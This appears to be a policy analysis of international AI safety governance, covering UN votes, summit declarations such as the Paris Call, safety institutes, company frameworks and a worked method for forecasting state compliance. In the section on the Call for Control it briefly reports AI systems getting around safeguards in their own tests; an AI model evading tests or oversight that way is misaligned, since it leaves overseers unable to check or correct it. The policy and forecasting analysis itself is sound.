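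During the preparations for Geneva, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions and asked each group to rank its priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that most groups put safety first, but governments put capacity-building first. These rankings are a better measure of what governments want than any of these votes. Many of the governments that let texts on "safe" AI pass by consensus may mainly have wanted access to AI.

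States talk about AI more than they used to. In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

### Was the 2026 split about safety?

In late November 2026 the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

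The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and it supports the panel and the Dialogue. It does not require governments to test or restrict AI models. A passage quoted in Kommersant says that states must respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The 2024 American resolution, which every state allowed to pass, contains almost the same sentence.

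The opponents' stated reasons had little to do with safety. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks had properly begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part in the next Dialogue.

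Canada, Japan and Norway voted against Russia's draft two weeks after endorsing a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI, described below, so a no vote on this text can't count as opposition to AI safety, though Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said Western states were using pretexts to put off important decisions. Govorit Moskva's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял российский проект резолюции по искусственному интеллекту* lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the supporters, and their votes don't show a shared view of safety either. States disagreed about the UN's role and probably about Russia.

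The American vote was even less informative than the others. In 2025 the United States and Argentina cast the only votes against the same committee's text on information technology for development, according to the United Nations record. In November 2026 the United States also voted against several texts on subjects such as investment and tax, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026).

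### From Bletchley to the Paris Call

Governments have made their more specific promises at summits outside the UN, where states and companies can choose whether to sign.

| Declaration | Who signed | Notable absences | Most checkable promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia | Support scientific study of frontier risks |
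| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on thresholds for severe risks before the next summit |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework before the next summit |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | About 60 governments and organisations, including China | US, Britain | Study AI's effects on work |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 governments and organisations, including the US and China | Few | None with a deadline |
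| Call for Control, September 2026 | 21 countries and the European Commission | US, China | None; it asks for new rules |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries at first, and ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta | Publish the results of safety tests |

In the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in England, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Natorski (2025) points out in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that they paired this warning with a promise of "enormous global opportunities", a balance he finds in most such texts. Governments did support a scientific assessment led by Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second a year later.

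At the 2025 Paris summit, the emphasis shifted from safety towards opportunity. The organisers replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's title, and Chesterman writes that many who attended thought it was more like a trade show than a forum for managing AI. The declaration contained little about catastrophic risk. Britain and the United States both refused to sign it. Britain complained that it did not deal adequately with security and global governance, while the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech. Their reasons were therefore nearly opposite, which a table of signatures would not show.

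The New Delhi summit drew the most signatures of any of these summits, but its signatories promised the least on safety. In Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), the UN Secretary-General tells the summit that a few wealthy countries or billionaires should not decide AI's future. Companies at the summit separately promised to publish data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages.

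AI safety returned to the agenda in September 2026 with the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which starts from recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards in their own tests. Its signatories wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also asked for shared reporting of incidents. France was not among the signatories when the call came out, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. It hosted its own declaration seven weeks later.

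The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed such calls but said the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

Support has fallen at the separate summits on military AI, though the General Assembly's votes on the subject don't show this decline. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, backed a call to action at The Hague in 2023. A similar number backed a more practical "blueprint" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Outsiders can hardly check whether states keep these promises, which concern matters such as human responsibility and chains of command inside armed forces.

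### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies. The best known are OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the other seven are Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

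The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one company, Sakana. According to the Canadian page, the text was still open to endorsements, which would explain the extra countries but not the missing company.

The declaration's wording also varies between countries. The Dutch version and the French one, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it. Anyone who wants to hold a government to the declaration therefore needs to check which text that government published.

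Some of its promises are firm enough to test:

- Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
- Developers will disclose the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models.
- They will also build ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.
- Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

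Other passages give signatories room to avoid acting. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and everyone promises to comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country that has none. On sharing incident reports, signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". There are no shared risk limits (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

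The declaration is less than a month old, so there is no record yet of how its signatories have acted on it. The companies' signatures matter more than the governments', because OpenAI and Anthropic train frontier models and none of the six original countries regulates either company at home. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign.

### Founding safety institutes

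A safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU endorsed plans to create or expand such bodies and to connect them. By the end of 2025, eight of the ten countries, all but Germany and Italy, had founded or announced one. But Britain, the United States and Japan already had theirs when they signed, so the selection effect again explains part of this record.

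| Government | Founded or announced | Size or later change |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million; renamed in February 2025 |
| United States | November 2023 | Congress allowed up to $10 million for 2024; renamed in June 2025 |
| Japan | February 2024 | Kept its name |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of an existing research institute |
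| France | January 2025 | Coordinates existing agencies |
| India | January 2025 | A network of universities and other partners |
| China | February 2025 | A network of existing institutions |

India and China set up institutes without endorsing the Seoul plan, so whether a state has an institute barely distinguishes those that endorsed the plan from those that did not. Budgets and staff would distinguish them better, but an institute that is a network of existing bodies has no single budget to compare.

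Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus away from bias and towards threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The United States also dropped "Safety", renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. The international network of institutes dropped the word at the end of 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

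Testing has continued under the new names. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to those it reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 under its old name. Its standing in Washington is less secure. When President Trump ordered a new system of government access to frontier models in June, he gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cyber security agency. Tanner and colleagues say CAISI's parent agency was relegated to a consultative role.

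### Setting risk thresholds

A risk threshold is the point at which an AI system is considered too dangerous, for example when a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The ministers at Seoul said they would work on thresholds for severe risks and have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Neither the Paris declaration of February 2025 nor the Paris Call contains any thresholds.

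Some governments have set computing thresholds that determine which AI developers have extra duties, but not when a developer must stop. EU law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶.

The companies at Seoul promised more than the ministers did. Each company promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit setting out the risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 companies had published such a policy. All 12 were among the 20 companies that eventually signed, so 60% of the signatories had published one, some of them after the deadline.

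The publication dates are more informative than the total. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks before they signed, so their promise did not predict anything they hadn't already done. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the eight days before the summit opened on 10 February 2025, and xAI released a draft at about the same time. Companies that would have written a framework anyway had no reason to choose the same week. The timing is some of the best evidence in these cases that a voluntary commitment changed what companies did, though it may have changed only when they did it. With no summit deadline for its final version, xAI missed its own target of May 2025 and published in August.

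Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, published a framework in July 2025 without having signed the Seoul commitments. None of the three Chinese companies that had signed them appears in METR's list.

### Testing before release

At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading developers that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of these developers had not given the British institute access to their models before release. By the end of that year, the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

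US policy now goes further than any declaration the country has signed. Under the order of 2 June 2026, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any licence or permit. The order does not mention testing, and Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this access would be used for CAISI's evaluations or kept separate from them. An agency could have a model for a month and look only for weaknesses that matter to national security.

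China makes developers do more before release. Since August 2023, three months before Bletchley, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to carry out a security assessment and register their models if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators concentrate on political content, so a model could pass and still pose the dangers that concerned the Bletchley signatories. But the assessment is required by law, whereas American companies can decline to share a model and lose only goodwill.

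Even when companies accept the promise, it is unclear exactly what it covers. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 and published its first, brief safety report some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them and had labelled the early version experimental. None of the Seoul texts defines a release, so outsiders could not determine who was right.

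### Sharing incident reports

Of their promises on AI safety, governments have done the least together on reporting incidents. The G7's Hiroshima Process is a voluntary scheme in which companies describe how they manage risks. About 20 organisations filed the first reports in 2025, which describe policies but rarely what went wrong. Ministers updated the scheme in May 2026. A month later, the G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents but did not mention the scheme in their texts.

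National and regional laws have moved faster. EU law has required developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents since August 2025. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. Neither rule came from a summit promise, and both apply to Google and Meta, which did not sign the Paris Call.

In the United States, Trump's June order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate on finding and fixing software flaws. Participation is voluntary and the clearinghouse covers only one kind of danger from AI, but it is more concrete than anything the Paris Call's signatories have agreed on incidents.

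### How well do companies keep their promises?

Governments can promise safe models, but companies have to build them. Researchers have therefore begun to score companies.

The closest thing to an audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues. It covers eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing, research into risks and protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model). The researchers set specific criteria for each promise and checked whether public information showed that the companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

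A company that scores zero there may still guard its models, because the method counts only what companies disclose, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The scores measure whether the public can verify a promise more than whether the company kept it, and a forecaster needs that verification. The study also has no comparison group of companies that promised nothing, so it cannot show that the promises made any difference.

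In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which later endorsed the Paris Call, scored the 12 frameworks published after Seoul against 65 criteria taken from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

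That last gap matters most for the Seoul promise, because no one can show that a company failed to stop if it never said when it would. The criteria are demanding, since AI developers have not had the decades that nuclear operators have had to learn to measure risk, but the companies themselves had promised to define intolerable risk. Most of the 12 delivered a document by the deadline, though far fewer included what it was supposed to contain.

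The Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of safety practices and includes some that made no promise at Seoul. In the summer 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic received the best grade, a C+. Zhipu AI, which had signed at Seoul, and DeepSeek, which had not, both failed. Two companies are too few to establish much, and the institute is a campaigning group, although a panel of outside experts set the grades. It has published newer editions, including one in summer 2026.

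### Did signing separate the states that acted?

The table compares five governments that host notable developers. The Paris Call column uses the longer Dutch list.

| State | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris summit, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 | Strongest relevant conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Testing agreements with five developers |
| China | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Assessment before release, required by law |
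| Britain | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Testing by a large public institute |
| France | Signed | Signed | Signed | Applies the EU's law on AI |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | National law in force since January 2026 |

France has the best record of signing, but its own institute is modest and its strongest obligations come from the EU. China and the United States have the weakest records of signing, but each has done something substantial. Britain did similar work in the year it refused to sign and in the years it signed. A likelihood ratio would be meaningless with only five states and no common measure of conduct, but knowing who signed would not have helped anyone guess the last column.

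The most demanding rules on this list went beyond anything their governments had promised at a summit. The EU agreed its AI Act largely in parallel with the Bletchley process, and South Korea's parliament passed its law in December 2024. Laws also bind companies that reject voluntary commitments. Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025 and is missing from the Paris Call, but it must still obey the Act if it offers its models in Europe.

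Legal obligations can be delayed too. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months. To do so, it had to amend the law publicly, which gave opponents a chance to object and set a new deadline that anyone could check. The Seoul ministers' work on thresholds also missed its deadline, but they never had to announce the delay.

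## How should a forecaster use a vote or declaration on AI safety?

A government's vote for AI safety should usually move a forecast of its conduct by only a few percentage points. The forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's earlier choices of which conduct to predict and which past cases to learn from.

### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the conduct and a date. Nobody can score a forecast that the United States will "take AI safety seriously", but anyone can check whether American law requires outside testing of the most capable models by the end of 2028.
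2. Choose a reference class, meaning the past cases that asked something similar of states.
3. Set a base rate from those cases. If there are only a few, (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) is a common rule of thumb that avoids estimates of 0% or 100%.
4. Find the at-risk group. For frontier AI, this is the few states whose companies train the most capable models. If they have behaved differently from other states, take the base rate from them alone.
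5. Update on the vote by multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio.
6. Update again on signs that cost the government more, such as a law, a budget, an inspection or a ratification.

The first step, defining the event to forecast, is difficult because small differences in wording can change the answer. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and experienced forecasters when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), this did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. If the question had asked only whether a government would "restrict a model", the suspension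 would have counted.

A forecaster can also easily count the same evidence twice. If every state in the reference class voted yes, the base rate already reflects the vote, so the forecaster should skip step 5. The forecaster should also skip it for a text that passed by consensus, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the question is whether a state will keep a promise on AI safety when doing so requires a real sacrifice, such as making a company delay a profitable model that failed a safety test. If the reference class has three earlier promises and no state made such a sacrifice to keep any of them, the rule of thumb gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20%.

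Now suppose that 95% of the states that will comply with a resolution vote yes on it, and so do 80% of the states that won't comply. The remaining 5% and 20% abstain or vote no.

- Odds before the vote = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Odds after a yes = 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.80 = 0.30, or about 23%
- Odds after an abstention or a no = 0.25 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.06, or about 6%

With these numbers, 83% of states vote yes, so the forecaster usually learns very little. A refusal moves the estimate much further, but only because so few compliers refuse. Other voting patterns would give different results from the same 20%.

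| Type of vote | Compliers voting yes | Non-compliers voting yes | Estimate after a yes | Estimate after an abstention or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular text, as above | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Text that costs nothing to support | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Text that many non-compliers avoid | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
| State that votes no on most texts | 25% | 10% | 38% | 17% |

The last row is the closest match for the United States at present. A forecaster would learn little from another American no vote, but a yes would be a surprise and should change a forecast more than a yes from Brazil or Japan.

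The ratios measured for landmines and cluster munitions are a reason to distrust the 6%. Applied to the same 20% estimate, they would give 29% or 13% after a yes vote, and 17% or 22% after an abstention or a no. A forecaster with no better evidence should therefore stay within a few points of 20%, however the state votes.

A law can move the estimate much further. Suppose 60% of compliers pass a binding law before the deadline, compared with 15% of non-compliers. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the estimate from 23% to 54%. If the deadline passes without a law, the estimate falls to 12%.

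Each further sign needs a ratio estimated among states that have already given the earlier signs, because signs tend to come together. For example, the same government might then fund a body to inspect its AI companies. Governments that have passed a law often fund an inspectorate whether or not they mean to use it. If, among states that already have the law, 80% of compliers and 60% of non-compliers do so, the ratio is only 1.3 and the estimate is 61%. If the figures among all states are half of compliers and a tenth of non-compliers, using them instead would give a ratio of 5 and an estimate of 86%, which is too high.

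### Will states adopt a global AI framework by November 2027?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. An Al Jazeera report, reprinted in the Dominican Republic Post as *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), quotes him calling on states "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight". But the UN's own news report, reprinted by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quotes him asking states only to "begin discussions". The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) suggests a third, more demanding version, in which the safeguards would be in place within a year.

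The start of talks and agreement on a framework are very different things to forecast. Talks could begin at an existing meeting, but a framework would have to cover most of Guterres's list: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

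The framework can change what the leading AI states do only if the General Assembly adopts it, the United States and China join, and both then act differently.

Guterres had set a deadline of 2026 for states to start negotiating on autonomous weapons, and they missed it, the Associated Press reported. Russia used the consensus rule in Geneva to block formal negotiations. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Britain and Japan had appeared on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories earlier that month.

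The Assembly can decide by majority, so the UN's scientific panel on AI is a closer precedent. The panel and the annual dialogue took 11 months to set up, from states' agreement in September 2024 to the decision recorded in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes UNGA Decision to Establish New Mechanisms Promoting International Cooperation* (2025). Neither can oversee anyone, but a framework with independent oversight would have to go from a speech to adoption in about the same time.

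Guterres will not be there to push for it, because he leaves office at the end of December 2026. When he spoke, states had not yet chosen his successor. The timing is also difficult because the year runs out in November, before the Assembly takes many of its votes in December. But states would not need a new forum. The day after the summit, Guterres told the Security Council to use the panel and the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The dialogue meets again in May 2027.

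China would be easier to win over to an Assembly framework than the United States, the other leading AI state. It votes for most Assembly texts and has sponsored one on AI, so its support would be likely but not very informative. The American government voted against appointing the panel's members, and President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That month he hosted technology executives who accepted a voluntary code of conduct, which suggests he prefers arrangements without the UN. He might still let a weak framework pass, just as his government let the Assembly create the panel.

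In the last stage, conduct counts as changed if by the end of 2028 both governments require independent tests for catastrophic risks before companies release their most capable models. The estimates below are illustrative judgements.

| Event | Estimate |
|---|---|
| States begin formal talks on a framework by 23 November 2027 | 60% |
| The Assembly adopts a framework by that date | 15% |
| The United States and China both join, if it does | 20% |
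| Both change their conduct, if they join | 10% |

The last three chances multiply to 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 0.3%. Doubling each gives only 2.4%, so the conclusion does not depend on the exact figures. The three chances are also negatively correlated, since a framework vague enough for Washington to accept is less likely to change what Washington does. If the definition of a framework also required independent oversight, the 15% should fall to a few percent.

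The 0.3% covers only this route. The United States or China could require such tests without a UN text. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected competition to continue.

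A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Named staff, a first real alert or a published threshold for sending alerts would each justify a larger update to a forecast than a yes vote at the UN.

### What other forecasters expect

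Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, have estimated the chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about whether both countries will be bound by such a treaty, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows slightly lower estimates for the same question a month later. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that both countries sign. The table also includes the survey on restricting releases and Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)*, a play-money market.

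| Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| US and China both sign an AI treaty | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
| US and China both party to an AI treaty | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| The same | August 2025 | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| US–China agreement restricting frontier research | March 2026 | 6% before 2027 |
| US, Britain or EU restricts an AI release | May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 |

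The treaty forecasts came from only about 20 people and are more than a year old, so they don't reflect the US–China dialogue, but they are still a useful check. If the chance is the same every year, 16% by 2030 works out at about 4% a year. The estimates above for Guterres's framework give a 3% chance of adoption with the US and China on board (15% × 20%). A framework would probably be weaker than a treaty and so easier to join, so 3% may be slightly low.

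Forecasters also think states are much more likely to sign a treaty than to be bound by it. They are right to separate the two, because many states have signed weapons treaties without ratifying them. The gap between a treaty and national action is larger. The median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a release by 2030, about three times the chance of a US–China treaty. These events also differ in who must act, since any one of the three governments could restrict a release alone, whereas a treaty needs two rivals to agree.

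Almost none of these forecasts has a score yet. The Metaculus question on being party to a treaty had an early deadline of 1 January 2025, which passed without one. The crowd's score was 98.2 out of a possible 100. For an event that doesn't happen, the site's formula is

score = 100 × (1 + log₂(1 − p))

where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. A score of 98.2 therefore corresponds to a forecast of about 1%. Anyone who had said 5% would still have scored 93. The 11 people who forecast Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?* also said 1%, and were also right. Neither result tells us much, because hardly anyone expected a treaty that soon. The harder forecasts, for 2030 and later, have years to run.

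Forecasters have a poor record on predicting AI's capabilities. In a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record), the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). If a treaty forecast assumes slow technical progress, that assumption may therefore be wrong, though this result doesn't show that the same people also underestimate diplomacy.

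AI systems may soon do much of this work. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that these systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that conditional forecasts remain a challenge. Estimating how much a signature would change a state's conduct requires a conditional forecast.

A better record will need smaller questions with earlier deadlines. In one attempt, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), professional forecasters estimated the chances of specific US–China measures on AI and nuclear weapons. Vague predictions don't help. The Atlantic Council published a collection of expert views before the September summit under the title *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), which continues "Don't count them out either". The full title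 would fit any outcome.

### How far does the comparison with weapons hold?

The weapons cases are more useful for judging how much a vote means than for estimating how often states will keep promises about AI. Four differences between weapons and AI affect that estimate, not all in the same direction.

Very few states and companies can train a frontier model, whereas almost any army can lay landmines. allAfrica reported Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at July's dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI before. Their votes in the Assembly are almost no evidence about frontier development, so a large majority there should barely change a forecast. An agreement between the few states and companies that can train these models should change it a lot, because it would cover most frontier development and there would be fewer parties to watch. The Montreal Protocol of 1987,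 which protects the ozone layer, restricted chemicals made mostly by a small number of companies, and Chesterman cites it as a rare case of swift international action.

Because AI development is concentrated in companies, a government's position matters less than it did for landmines. But Natorski finds that states still make the decisive choices in international AI talks, and the American order of 12 June showed that a government can quickly cut off access to a model.

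A forecaster should lower the odds that states will keep any promise to slow or stop AI development, because AI has civilian value. A country that gives up landmines loses only a weapon, while one that gives up a more capable model may lose economic growth and medical advances. The odds should drop much less for promises to test models or report incidents, since companies can keep selling their products. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, is sceptical of banning AI techniques partly because they have both civilian and military uses.

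But AI's civilian value also gives other countries leverage that supporters of the landmine ban never had. President Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale". If a large market such as the EU required testing by law for market access, a forecaster should raise the estimate for American companies too, regardless of how the United States voted.

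Software is also harder to inspect than a minefield, so violators are less likely to be caught. This should reduce expected compliance and bring the likelihood ratio of a yes vote closer to 1. The effect should be largest for promises about how companies use models internally, and smaller for limits on very large data centres, which are difficult to hide. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But she accepts that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Inspection is the most obvious source of that confidence, so consent to inspectors should raise a forecast of compliance much more than a signature does.

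AI changes so quickly that a rule written for the models of 2027 may not fit those of 2029, whereas a mine laid in 1997 is much like one laid today. A detailed agreement on AI is therefore less likely to stay useful. But fast progress also makes a crisis more likely, and Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions require one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If it happened, experts thought it as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31% by then. This should raise estimates for agreements in the 2030s, but it adds very little to a one-year forecast.

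Rivalry also carries over from the weapons cases to AI, where it is at least as strong as it was over landmines. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw AI as a shared risk for the United States and China but expected competition to get in the way. Companies have the same problem. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead, according to the Dominican Republic Post. Given this rivalry, a forecaster should lower the estimated probability that either country restrains itself alone, and should forecast the two countries' behavior together.

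Declarations on AI are as easy to make as declarations on weapons were, so there is no reason to give them a higher likelihood ratio. States can also withdraw from commitments when they feel threatened, so the estimated probability of compliance should fall as the forecast period gets longer. For example, if a state has a 60% chance of complying in the first year and a 5% chance of withdrawing in each later year, its chance of still complying in the fifth year is 0.60 × 0.95⁴, or 49%.

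The yearly discount should probably be larger for AI than for landmines. Finland destroyed its mines and will need years to make new ones at home, but a company that has only paused a training run can restart it as soon as its government allows.
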